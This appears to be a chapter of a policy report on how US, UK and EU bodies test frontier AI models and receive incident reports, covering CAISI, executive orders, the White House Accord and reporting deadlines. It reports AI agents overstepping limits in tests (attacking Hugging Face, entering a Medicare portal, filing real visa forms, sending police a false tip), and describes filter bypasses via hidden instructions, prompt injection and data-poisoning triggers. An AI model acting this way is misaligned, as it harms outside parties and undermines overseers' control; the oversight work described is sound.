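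Biden went further that October with the White House's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* (2023), usually called Executive Order 14110. It used the Defense Production Act, which gives the president powers over industry for national defence, to direct the Commerce Department to require regular reports from companies building or planning to build very capable models. The reports were to cover the company's training plans, how it protected the model from theft, and the results of its safety tests.

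The duty applied to any model trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, or 10²³ if the model learned mainly from biological sequences. Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report their clusters' location and computing power. The smallest cluster covered would need at least eleven and a half days at its theoretical top speed to train a model above the 10²⁶ threshold. Officials could check these figures fairly easily, but the amount of computing used to train a model is only a rough guide to what it can do. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, which ended the reporting duty.

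In August 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI voluntarily signed the first testing agreements with the US AI Safety Institute, which the Biden administration had set up within NIST. Two months later, the White House's *National Security Memorandum on AI* (2024) divided the government's work among agencies. The institute would lead unclassified testing and be the developers' main point of contact. The NSA would develop classified tests of whether a model could help with cyber attacks. NNSA would do the same for nuclear and radiological weapons, and would work out how to move a company's model quickly and securely into a government facility.

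The memorandum also required any agency that tested a model to send its results to the institute within 30 days, so one office would in principle have all the government's findings. If an agency concluded that a model could seriously harm public safety, the institute would tell the developer and pass on any advice.

### CAISI's agreements with five developers

The Trump administration renamed the institute CAISI in June 2025. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the change as a move away from regulation "under the guise of national security", but CAISI kept testing models for much the same dangers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. On 5 May 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had also renegotiated its agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to fit the administration's priorities.

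Under the agreements, CAISI can examine a model before and after its public release. Developers frequently supply a version with some or all of its safeguards removed, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. A finished model normally refuses dangerous requests, so a tester who asks it how to grow a pathogen may learn only that it refuses. With the safeguards off, the tester can find out what the model knows. A thief who copied the model, or a user who got around its safeguards, would have access to roughly the same knowledge. CAISI would need to test the finished model separately to find out how well the safeguards work.

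Other agencies have much of the expertise these tests need, so CAISI convenes the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce, a group of government specialists in AI and national security. Evaluators from other agencies can take part in the tests and regularly give feedback through the taskforce. The agreements also allow testing on classified systems.

By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased leading models. The total appears to include models already on sale, so it is unclear how often officials saw a model early enough to affect its release. The evaluations may also have varied widely in depth. In *Microsoft, Google and xAI will let the government test their AI models* (Gold, 2026), Jessica Ji of Georgetown University said that CAISI had fewer technical staff and less computing power than the big technology companies. She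 thought the agreements might give it more resources.

CAISI's position is also insecure. As of May 2026, Congress had not given it permanent legal standing, and that spring a new director, Collin Burns, lost the job after four days. Burns had worked at Anthropic and OpenAI, and White House officials were reportedly concerned about his links to Anthropic because the administration was in a dispute with the company. Chris Fall replaced him. A developer that hands over an unprotected model must therefore trust an office whose leadership and instructions can change at short notice.

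Tom's Hardware described the five companies as every major American frontier developer. Meta was not among them, although it attended White House talks on testing in August and signed the Accord in September.

### Executive Order 14409

In April 2026, Anthropic announced that its Mythos model was far ahead of others in cyber security. The company kept it from general release and briefed senior officials on its abilities. The White House then began considering a formal review of new models.

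Trump was due to sign a draft order on 21 May but rejected it hours beforehand, reportedly because David Sacks, his former adviser on AI, had raised concerns. According to the lobbying firm BGR, some industry officials wanted to cut the draft's 90 days of government access to 14, and the signed order set the period at 30. TNW's *Trump quietly signs a downsized AI executive order* described the 90 days as mandatory testing, but BGR, which compared the two versions, treated access as voluntary in both. Sean Cooksey, a BGR director and former counsel to Vice President JD Vance, thought the two versions were practically the same apart from the shorter period.

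The Treasury, the NSA and CISA lead the work on frontier models. They had 60 days to create a classified process for benchmarking a model's cyber abilities and to design a voluntary framework with developers. Under the framework, a model would go through the following steps.

1. The developer asks the government whether a model it is building counts as a covered frontier model.
2. Officials measure the model's cyber abilities against the classified threshold.
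3. If the model is covered, the developer can give the government access to it for up to 30 days.
4. The developer and the government choose trusted partners, who receive the model next and can use it to strengthen critical infrastructure.
5. The developer releases the model more widely.

The White House's text is more ambiguous about the second step than most summaries are. The NSA's director makes "such a determination", which could mean setting the threshold or deciding whether a particular model passes it. BGR took it to mean the final decision on which models are covered. Either way, the director must consult the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA. The Commerce Department, which contains CAISI, is consulted on the system's design but is not on this shorter list.

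Under the order, the 30-day period is the time before the developer gives the model to trusted partners, and the partners' early access has no set length. Officials could therefore see a model well over a month before its public launch. News reports have tended to simplify the 30-day period. Reuters' *Meta, Anthropic, Google, OpenAI to meet with Trump White House* (2026), for example, described it as the time before public release.

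The threshold covers only cyber abilities. A model that gave expert help with a pathogen but was poor at hacking would fall outside the order's definition, though CAISI could still test it under a separate agreement with the developer.

Developers also cannot enforce the order's confidentiality and intellectual-property terms against the government in court because the order, like many executive orders, creates no enforceable rights. If an official leaked a company's model, the company would have to seek compensation under a separate contract or other laws.

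The clause on mandatory licensing is similarly limited because agencies keep their powers under other laws. The export controls that took Anthropic's Fable 5 off the market that same month also covered its Mythos 5 model. Forlini (2026) reports in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that the government then worked with Anthropic to strengthen the models' security before they became available again.

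Another section of the order deals with the flaws that AI models find in software. It gave the Treasury 30 days to form a clearinghouse, in consultation with the NSA, CISA and the National Cyber Director. AI companies and infrastructure operators take part voluntarily. The clearinghouse is supposed to coordinate the search for flaws, confirm that they are real, decide which repairs are most urgent and help distribute them.

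Suppose two companies' models find the same flaw in a program that many banks use. Each company might report it to the program's maker in a different form, without knowing about the other's report. The clearinghouse could recognise that both reports describe the same flaw, confirm it and arrange for the banks to get a fix.

### The framework that companies saw in August

The White House announced on 3 August that the framework was complete, but did not publish it. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The next day, White House staff went through the framework with a group that also included Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and some smaller firms. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported that even Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had not seen the details before the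 meeting. Both reports can be true if the companies had seen only the earlier draft.

Most of what outsiders know about the framework comes from people who attended the meetings or heard about them. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that it covers closed models, which the developer controls, if they have state-of-the-art abilities and pose national-security risks. It excludes open models, whose files anyone can download. Officials had not clearly defined "state of the art" or "national-security risk". This description is hard to reconcile with the order, which bases coverage on a classified cyber threshold.

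During the 30 days, the model would stay in a high-security environment, with detailed logs of who used it. Officials from several offices would join the review. They encouraged companies to submit models that were almost ready for release instead of early versions, which makes the results more relevant to the final product. But by then a company may have been using the model internally for months.

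Employees would also have limited access to the model during the review. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, took these employees to be the developer's own staff. If so, the review would restrict a company's internal use of an unreleased model, which no other American channel does. But the wording in Axios' report could also refer to government employees.

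It is unclear which companies have joined. Nolan reported that those at the meeting agreed to the arrangement. Forlini, writing on the day, could not tell whether the framework was final, and noted that attendees had suggested a later event connected with it. The White House does not appear to have published a list of participants since. Because the framework is voluntary, a company that agreed in August may still decide not to submit its next model.

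The better evidence of cooperation comes from before the framework existed. Officials worked closely with OpenAI before it released GPT-5.6 on 9 July, and on 21 July Google said it had given the government early access to its 3.5 Flash Cyber model. Semafor expected the framework to resemble these existing reviews, so it may have changed little for the largest developers beyond putting the procedure in writing.

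### The White House Accord

By September 2026, several AI executives were suggesting that the industry slow down or risk losing control of its models. On 29 September, Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord, formally the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Each company promised four layers of control. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* quotes much of the text.

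1. Internal controls monitor the model during training and use, particularly for cyber, biological and chemical dangers. They should also stop it from hacking or entering computer systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that staff fix any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

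The companies also agreed to meet regularly to improve their standards, and accepted that turning the promises into law might eventually make sense. For now, the Accord is voluntary and adds no regulatory requirements (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Trump called it "morally binding".

None of the four layers involves the government. The auditors' findings go to the company's board, and officials learn about them only if the company chooses to share them. Business Today's *Trump's AI push* reported that companies can select their own evaluators, need not publish the results and face no stated penalty for breaking their promises. On its own, the Accord is therefore closer to a self-regulation plan than to a consultation channel.

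The companies' regular meetings are somewhat like INPO, the nuclear utilities' inspection body, except that INPO sends its own teams to every member's plants and can compare what they find. Business Standard's *US AI accord* pointed out that the Accord sets no common auditor or testing method. So one company's auditor might spend a month trying to make a model misbehave while another's mainly reads the company's paperwork, and both could report that the controls were working.

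### The Super Intelligence Force

Government officials became more directly involved in October. Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. Its name follows an order he signed the same day as the Accord. The order told agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" where the law allows.

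The Force adopted its charter at its first official meeting on 15 October (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs the Force. The other leaders are Emil Michael, who runs technology at the Defense Department; Scott Kupor, who heads the government's personnel office; and Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer-protection and competition agency.

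The Singapore broadcaster CNA described the division of work. Michael leads a committee on reporting and response, Kupor one on critical infrastructure, and Ferguson one on law enforcement and responsibility. Clayton and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, run a separate working group on carrying out the Accord. Sacks, whose objections reportedly stopped the May draft, is leading a study of AI risks. The president's science advisers will write the report, which will cover cybersecurity and infrastructure, biosecurity and dual-use applications, and the control of models.

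Michael's committee comes closest to being a consultation channel. It is developing ways for companies to warn the government early about breaches, hacks, jailbreaks (methods of getting around a model's safeguards) and other problems, and to report them in a standard format. Participants in the first meeting did not discuss new laws or rules. But the Force's leaders warned companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification", and Clayton said the FTC or the Justice Department would deal with any wrongdoing. Because the FTC's chairman helps lead the Force, companies may ask their lawyers to review each warning before sending it, which could delay it.

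On 3 December, members of the Force met the Accord's signatories, with SpaceX representing xAI, its AI business. According to CNA, they agreed that by 31 December 2026 each company would form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce how it would introduce the controls on its models. By 31 January 2027, the companies would have minimum standards for those controls in place. They would also "aim to" have their board committees meet by then to review compliance, which is a weaker promise than the others.

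The schedule leaves little time for checking. The auditors will start work up to a month before the minimum standards take effect, so at first they may have only the company's plans to assess. A board committee that meets at the end of January can ask whether the controls exist, but will have almost no record of how well they work. The White House set up the Force for 120 days, a term that would end around 12 February 2027. Unless Trump extends it, another body will have to check whether the companies kept their promises.

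### Where the American mandates overlap

The Commerce Department has made CAISI the industry's main point of contact for testing commercial AI. But since June 2026, developers have also had to deal with several other offices on closely related subjects.

| Task | CAISI | NSA | Super Intelligence Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing models | Runs tests under its agreements, with help from other agencies | Helps develop the classified cyber benchmark | Has commissioned a general report on risks |
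| Judging a model | Gives its findings to the developer | Its director makes the determination on covered models | Has announced no role |
| Setting standards | Develops best practices with industry | Works on the cyber threshold | Agrees dates for the Accord's controls |
| Handling incidents and flaws | May discover them during tests | Advises the Treasury's clearinghouse | Is designing the system of early warnings |

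A hypothetical company has an agreement with CAISI and has signed the Accord. It trains a model that is unusually good at finding software flaws, and during an internal test the model breaks into another firm's computers. CAISI may already be testing an earlier version. The company would ask the government whether the June order covers the new model, and the answer would depend on the NSA's director. It could send any software flaws the model found to the Treasury's clearinghouse. It would be expected to warn Michael's committee about the break-in, and Clayton and Cairncross's working group might ask whether the Accord's controls had failed.

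Some duplication is useful. CAISI's testers might miss something that an NSA specialist would recognise, and a company that has fallen out with one office could still talk to another. The risk is that each office has only some of the relevant information. CAISI could finish its tests without hearing about the break-in, or the NSA could assess the model's cyber abilities without seeing evidence of how it behaves when nobody has asked it to attack anything.

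The TRAINS Taskforce could help because its members come from several agencies, but it is an expert group with no authority to settle disagreements between those agencies. Biden's 2024 memorandum was meant to solve the problem by requiring all test results to be sent to one office within 30 days. The June order has no similar rule.

### The British and European channels

Britain has a simpler arrangement, in which developers voluntarily give UK AISI access to their models. The European Union relies more on legal powers. Its AI Office enforces the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. Its powers to enforce these rules took effect on 2 August 2026, according to the training company Enterprise DNA.

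| | UK AISI | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|
| Convener | The British government's science and technology department | The European Commission |
| Legal basis | Voluntary agreements | The AI Act, with fines |
| What passes | Models for testing, and findings in return | Documents and information on request, and access to a model if these are not enough |
| Protection | The agreements and the government's security rules | A legal duty of confidentiality |
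| Who can check | Ministers and Parliament | EU courts, which can review fines |

UK AISI can see a model before release, and a developer can agree to unusual tests without a long legal procedure. Nolan reports that in July 2026, for example, the institute tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI with internet access and with important cyber safeguards switched off. The institute is not a regulator, so it can't fine a company that provides an older model or declines to answer a question. It has to offer developers something they want, such as skilled testers and advice from British security specialists.

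Under Article 91 of the act, the AI Office can require a developer to provide the documents it has to keep and any other information needed to check compliance. The Office must state the purpose of the request and set a deadline. If the information is not enough, Article 92 lets the Office evaluate the model directly, through the developer's online service or by other means, including the source code. A developer that refuses or gives misleading information can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

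The Office's powers are less useful for learning about a model early, because most of the act's duties apply when a developer puts the model on the European market. The act also leaves national security to the EU's member states, and the Office has no intelligence service. It could demand a developer's test results on the three pages of pathogen instructions, but would struggle to explain which step had held back a real weapons programme. UK AISI could more easily find that out from colleagues elsewhere in government if the developer showed it the three pages.

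A legal demand may also affect what companies say. A developer that receives one will probably have its lawyers answer only the question in the letter, whereas engineers working with UK AISI might mention an odd result that nobody had asked about. The AI Act partly allows for this by letting the Office begin a "structured dialogue" before it sends a formal request. The company can talk more freely at that stage, though it knows the same officials can later compel it to answer. CAISI has no such power, so an American developer can decline to answer its questions.

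## What information passes in each direction?

An American developer can decline to answer CAISI's questions, so US officials mostly learn what companies choose to tell them. Companies share findings about what a model can do, access to the model itself, and news of security breaches and accidents. In return, they hope to get threat intelligence, expert advice and test results.

The Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit supported by large AI companies, distinguished routine information sharing from urgent incident reporting in slides for a May 2026 workshop, published as NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026). Information sharing is continuous, runs in several directions and helps everyone learn. Incident reporting is a formal notice to an authority, within a set time, that something has gone wrong. The Forum warned officials not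 to design sharing schemes that accidentally trigger reporting duties. If mentioning a half-understood problem to a government tester set off a legal deadline, company lawyers would soon tell engineers not to mention such problems.

### Findings about a model, and the model itself

A developer can describe a dangerous ability to officials or let them test for it themselves. A description is quicker and reveals less, and Anthropic began with one in April 2026, when it briefed senior officials on what Mythos could do. But to interpret a description, officials need to know which version the company tested, what it asked the model, how many times it tried and which tools the model could use. A model that "explained how to grow the pathogen" may have done so once in a thousand attempts with its safeguards off, or every time a customer asked.

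Testers with access to the model can settle these points themselves, but that access is valuable and needs protecting, especially if the developer has removed the safeguards. In *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) listed four qualities that a government office should have before companies confide in it: good information security, technical competence, the authority and resources to act, and independence. They thought governments would need considerable time and talent to develop all four.

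Companies also have reason to report attacks on their own systems. Someone who copies a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, can keep using the model whatever its developer does next. In January 2025, CISA published a playbook for voluntarily reporting cyber incidents involving AI. *Improving communication between government and industry leaders* (Chipman, 2025) explains that companies can take part anonymously. Anonymity may make a hesitant company more willing to report, but it also makes it harder for an analyst to follow up with a question or a warning.

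### Two proposals from 2024

Two groups of researchers developed much of the current thinking on these reports in 2024. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien et al., 2024) proposed a procedure for reporting dangerous abilities in AI models, adapted from software security, where a researcher who finds a flaw tells the program's maker privately and gives it time to prepare a fix before publishing.

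1. A finder, such as the developer or an outside researcher, obtains evidence that a model has a dangerous ability.
2. The finder reports it to a coordinator, ideally an office that Congress has chosen within the US government.
3. The coordinator passes the important reports to "defenders", the agencies and companies that can analyse the danger and respond.
4. The defenders use the time before the ability becomes public to prepare.

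Unlike a software maker, who can usually repair a flaw, an AI developer may be unable to remove a harmful ability without damaging useful ones, so defenders' preparation matters more. In one of the paper's hypothetical cases, a developer discovers before release that its model is good at cyber attacks, and the government and AI companies use that skill to protect critical infrastructure. In another, someone improves an openly available tool for biological design. Nobody can withdraw such a tool, so governments track its progress and gradually develop countermeasures.

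O'Brien and colleagues also found that many of the experts they interviewed thought existing definitions of a dangerous capability were too vague. A company may report everything and overwhelm the coordinator if it fears punishment for staying silent, or report too little if it thinks the law protects only certain kinds of report.

Kolt and colleagues, several of whom worked at the AI developer Google DeepMind, focused on who should receive which information. They proposed that only the government see commercially sensitive details, such as how a company was training its next model. Information about safety tests, accidents, near misses and safeguards would also go to other developers and independent experts. Developers would have to contribute such information in order to receive it, which would stop a company from learning from its rivals' mistakes while hiding its own. Kolt and colleagues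 admitted that the categories overlap. For example, a new method of controlling a model is a safety measure, but it may also be a trade secret.

By the end of 2026, American officials and companies had adopted parts of both plans. The June order lets trusted partners use a covered model to strengthen infrastructure before the model's general release, much as in O'Brien's cyber example. Federal agencies have written common definitions of incidents and near misses. Companies in the Frontier Model Forum exchange warnings with one another. But Congress has not created the central coordinator, and the Treasury's clearinghouse handles software flaws, not dangerous abilities in general. Independent experts have gained the least, because the Forum's exchange is closed to them. Either paper's influence on these decisions is hard to judge, because aviation and cyber defence already had similar reporting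 systems.

### How long the warnings took in 2026

According to TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed roughly 30 unauthorised actions by AI agents between July and October 2026. Agents are AI systems that carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision, and these had acted outside the tests their developers were running. About half of the actions affected an outside organisation. The article's author, an executive at the security company Mitiga, believes the total is probably over 80, but that figure is a personal tally.

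From 11 to 13 July, OpenAI agents in a cyber-security test attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI did not conclude until 20 July, four days later, that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to the technical report it published in August.

On 18 June, an OpenAI agent had also accessed the Medicare portal of Services Australia, the agency that handles public health insurance payments. OpenAI told the Australian government on 10 September.

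Anthropic detected several incidents involving its models in late September and reported them to the authorities, according to RMF24's *Incydent z AI. Model wysyłał fałszywe wnioski wizowe i zgłosił fikcyjne zabójstwo*. In the best-known one, a practice copy of a US visa form failed to load, so a model found the real form on the State Department's website and submitted it there, according to Hoefer (2026), *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*. Anthropic's agents filed 20 incomplete applications between May and August. The department processed none of them and said its systems had not been compromised. In another incident, a model sent Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide.

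| Developer and affected body | When it happened | What followed | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Hugging Face | 11–13 July | OpenAI identified its agents on 20 July | 9 days from the start |
| OpenAI, Services Australia | 18 June | OpenAI told the government on 10 September | 84 days |
| Anthropic, US visa site | May to August | Anthropic detected it in late September | About four months or more from the first application |
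| Anthropic, Philadelphia police | 18 July | Anthropic told the police in early October | About 11 weeks |
| Google, three companies | May | Google confirmed the breach | About four months |

Some delays in the table end when the developer worked out what had happened, and others end when it told the people affected. Anthropic took 72 days to notice the Philadelphia tip and then about a week to tell the police, who complained of a delay of roughly two months in detecting and reporting it. A stricter notification deadline would have saved a few days at most. The 84 days in Australia could reflect slow detection, slow notification or both.

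Evidence is also lost during long delays. TechRadar points out that many organisations keep their computer logs for 90 days. One that received its warning after 84 days would have less than a week to save the oldest relevant records. Until it heard from the developer, it wouldn't know to look for anything the agent left behind, such as a new access token or altered code.

Anthropic had already disclosed on 30 July that its models had broken into three organisations during tests. According to PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*, the company argued that developers test models before release because they don't yet know what the models can do. That is a fair defence of testing, but it justifies the test conditions less well. TechRadar reported that a misunderstanding with an evaluation partner had left the test machines connected to the internet, although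 the models' instructions described an offline simulation.

### What counts as an incident

On 16 October 2026, the American agencies NIST, NSA and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, voluntary guidance for companies that train or test powerful agents. The guidance defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take and that break limits its operator had set, whether to define the task or to keep humans in charge. For example, the agent might contact a stranger, make a payment or move a machine without permission. It need not hack anything or affect an outsider.

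The visa applications appear to fit this definition well. An ordinary cyber attack targets a computer system or its data, while in a control incident the AI system causes the trouble. One event can be both, as when a test agent breaks into another company's network.

A near miss is an event that could foreseeably have become a control incident but did not. Suppose an agent tries to leave its test environment and a filter blocks the connection. Nobody is harmed, but if the same thing happens at three companies, officials may recognise a weakness that each company had dismissed as an oddity. Hoefer notes that the research group GovAI has also recommended reporting near misses and encouraging companies to report early and frankly.

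The definition of a control incident excludes actions that an attacker caused. If someone hides an instruction on a web page and the agent obeys it, the agencies do not treat the result as primarily a control incident. Hoefer considers this a careful distinction because an agent that obeys a criminal has a different fault from one that breaks its limits unprompted. A TechRadar article objects that the exclusion leaves a blind spot for potential victims.

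Both points are reasonable, but the definition is also hard to apply in practice, because a developer often won't know whether an attacker was involved until it has examined the records. If its duty to report depended on the cause, it could delay reporting until the investigation finished. The distinction is more useful for sorting incidents afterwards than for deciding which ones need an early warning.

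The agencies ask companies reporting to the government to meet their legal duties first, including any duty to report cyber incidents to CISA and law enforcement. Companies can then voluntarily tell CAISI and the NSA's AI security centre about control incidents and near misses. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* adds that these reports should focus on what the agent did without permission and why. Officials would learn little about a model from a notice that a server had been broken into.

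A good explanation needs evidence, so the agencies want companies to keep tamper-resistant logs, copies of the model and records of actions that safeguards blocked. Humans should verify the main facts, and companies should cross-check them with models from a different family. The National Law Review warns that the guidance does not mention legal privilege, which can keep some communications with lawyers out of court. Companies may therefore be careful about how much they write down.

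NIST plans to revise its main manual on computer incidents, possibly with one part on attacks against AI systems and another on misuse and malfunctions, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*.

### Reporting deadlines in California and Europe

Two sets of rules already give developers fixed deadlines for reporting incidents to governments. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) requires frontier developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Companies can voluntarily sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories report serious incidents to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities.

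| Rule | Event | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours |
| SB 53 | Any other critical safety incident | 15 days |
| EU code | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| EU code | Serious cyber-security breach, including theft of a model's weights | 5 days |
| EU code | A death | 10 days |
| EU code | Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

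California's definition is narrow. It covers the theft of a model, or loss of control over one, if someone dies or is injured as a result. It also covers harm from a catastrophic risk, and a model deceiving its developer to escape controls in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely, unless the developer was running a test to provoke that behaviour. The visa applications and the false police tip would probably not have qualified, since they injured nobody and do not seem to have made a catastrophe more likely.

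The European categories are broader. An agent that broke into a health insurer's system might well have triggered the five-day deadline. But the AI Act's main duties begin when a developer puts a model on the European market, so it is less clear how the code would apply to an accident with a model still in testing.

In both systems, the reporting deadline is counted from when the developer learns of the incident, or of its model's part in it. A company could take 72 days to notice a problem and still report it on time. This is fair to a company that honestly did not know, but it gives companies no direct incentive to look harder for incidents. A regulator who wanted faster warnings would also have to ask how the company monitors its agents.

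Another problem with a short deadline, raised in the Forum's slides, is that companies may not have time to analyse an incident properly before they must report it. The Forum's members have an obvious interest in longer deadlines, but an early report can be wrong. The European code deals with this by asking for a brief initial report, updates at least every four weeks while the problem continues, and a final report within 60 days of its resolution.

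SB 53 also requires the largest developers to send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, normally every three months. California therefore receives information about internal use that the federal government gets only through voluntary arrangements.

### The federal early-warning system

The Super Intelligence Force reacted to Anthropic's disclosures before it had its own reporting system. It said that telling the government and repairing the harm were a mandatory and critical national-security duty, and it demanded full cooperation with federal and state law enforcement. RMF24 observed that the statement specified no penalty for late reporting.

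About a week later, NIST, the NSA and CISA published their explicitly voluntary guidance. The next day, Clayton cited the visa applications as a reason to consider compulsory reporting. A company that read all three could tell that officials wanted to hear from it quickly, but not whether the law required it to contact them.

Emil Michael, the defence official designing the early-warning system, has to settle several details that the earlier statements left open. Companies need to know which near misses to report, whom to call at night, and whether a first report can be incomplete. Officials also need a way to pass warnings on from Washington, so that a call about the Medicare portal reaches Australia.

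MeriTalk reports that Clayton also wanted Anthropic to help the affected organisations patch their systems, which is the kind of response a warning is meant to enable. The Forum similarly cautioned against treating a duty to report as a substitute for the ability to respond.

### What governments send back

Governments can give developers intelligence about who is trying to steal, copy or misuse their models. The NSA's warning about Chinese companies copying American models was public, but agencies can share more detail with staff who hold security clearances. That detail is especially useful when an attack is hard to recognise from inside the company.

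*AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) gives the example of poisoned training data. An attacker publishes text that a developer is likely to collect, and the text trains the model to misbehave when it sees a particular phrase. In 2025 a security researcher working alone did this to the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 by placing text in public code repositories. Researchers at Anthropic found that 250 malicious documents were enough to plant such a trigger in models of very different sizes. A developer that collects billions of documents has little chance of finding 250 by hand, but an intelligence agency watching the attacker might know where to look.

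Banerjee and Aarne propose an information sharing and analysis centre for AI, like those that banks and water companies use. The Department of Homeland Security would set it up, and developers and security agencies would both contribute. They also want teams from the intelligence agencies to carry out practice attacks on AI companies' infrastructure. These exercises would show a company how a foreign service might get in, and officials would not have to reveal how they know.

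Test results are the most concrete information governments send back. OpenAI reported in September 2025 that CAISI had found two new security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that can use websites for its user. An attacker who combined them with a trick that took over the agent could have controlled the computer the agent was using and impersonated the user on other sites. The attack worked about half the time. OpenAI said it fixed the flaws within one business day.

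UK AISI tested the safeguards against biological misuse in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, and sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports of weaknesses. OpenAI fixed some by changing its software and others by changing how it trained its filters or enforced its policies.

Anthropic gave both institutes early versions of the filters that protect its Claude models. The testers got past them by using hidden instructions, including false claims that a human had already approved a request, and by disguising harmful text in codes. One method worked so widely that Anthropic redesigned part of its safeguards instead of patching a single gap.

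These exchanges worked partly because the testers had more access than ordinary customers. They could use models without safeguards and, in some cases, see how the filters reached a decision. This let them try an attack, learn why it had failed and improve it. The public accounts come from the companies, which describe problems they have already fixed. These accounts are good evidence that government testers can find real faults, but they do not show how many faults remained.

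### Turning secret knowledge into a filter

Classified expertise can also reach a company as a working tool, as when Anthropic built its nuclear classifier from NNSA's list of indicators. In preliminary results on artificial questions, the classifier caught 94.8% of harmful questions and raised no false alarms.

Real conversations are a much harder test because harmful ones are rare. Suppose 10 in a million conversations are harmful, and a classifier wrongly flags 0.1% of the others.

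- It raises about 1,000 false alarms, since 999,990 × 0.001 is almost exactly 1,000.
- If it catches 94.8% of the harmful conversations, it finds nine or ten.
- Reviewers therefore have about 1,010 conversations to read, and fewer than one in a hundred is harmful.

Cutting the false-positive rate to 0.01% would reduce the false alarms to about 100, but more than nine out of ten flags would still be wrong.

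Zero errors in a small test do not establish either rate. A common statistical rule is that if a classifier makes no mistakes on *n* harmless examples, its true error rate on such examples could still be as high as about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. After 100 harmless questions, the limit would be 3%, or about 30,000 false alarms in a million harmless conversations. Anthropic would need about 3,000 harmless questions with no mistakes to support a claimed error rate of 0.1%.

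Anthropic reviews flagged conversations with a second tool, and this step is essential to the system. If a developer forwarded every flag to the government, officials would mostly receive conversations from students, engineers and people asking about the news.

### Exchanges among the companies

Developers learn things about attacks that their competitors also need to know. A jailbreak that works on one company's model may work on others. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* records that the Forum's members signed an agreement in March 2025 to warn each other. The agreement covers three kinds of information, which the Forum describes in *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*.

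- **Vulnerabilities** are weaknesses in a model or its safeguards, such as a jailbreak or poisoned training data.
- **Threats** are attempts to break into a model or manipulate it, including information about who may be responsible.
- **Capabilities of concern** are abilities that could cause harm on a large scale, such as helping with biological weapons or cyber attacks, or acting autonomously.

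The Forum spent about a year working out the agreement's scope and legal protections with its members' experts and lawyers. It limited the agreement to serious risks to national security and public safety.

About a year after the signing, the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reported that members had exchanged collections of jailbreaks, security flaws and improved safety procedures. They had also used the agreement to develop test data and guidance for questions whose answers could help either a legitimate researcher or an attacker. The Forum said the exchange had helped members improve their security, but it did not say how many warnings they had shared or give an example of an attack that a warning had prevented. Without such details, it is hard to tell how much members use the channel.

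The agreement also does not cover some important companies. Chris Meserole, the Forum's executive director, testified to a congressional subcommittee in June 2026 that its members were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI (Meserole (2026)). Neither xAI nor Nvidia was on the list, though both later signed the White House Accord. The Forum planned to try sharing information with non-members, beginning with other frontier developers.

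Governments do not receive these warnings automatically. The Forum takes no part in compulsory incident reporting, although its founding purpose includes exchanges with governments and it hopes to create more channels for them. The agreement's categories also fit flaws and attacks better than accidents. A member could report that its agent had ended up on a visa site as evidence of a worrying capability, but the three definitions do not call for an account of the member's own mistakes.

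### Did companies keep their promises to share?

In 2023, AI companies promised the White House that they would share information on risks with each other and with governments. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examines whether the 16 companies that eventually signed kept this and seven other promises.

The researchers divided the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no questions. Four concerned information sharing: whether the company shared with other companies, whether it shared with governments, whether it took part in a forum or similar mechanism, and whether that forum shared information on risks. The researchers searched each company's public documents up to 31 December 2024 and gave the company one point for each question on which they found enough evidence, and zero otherwise.

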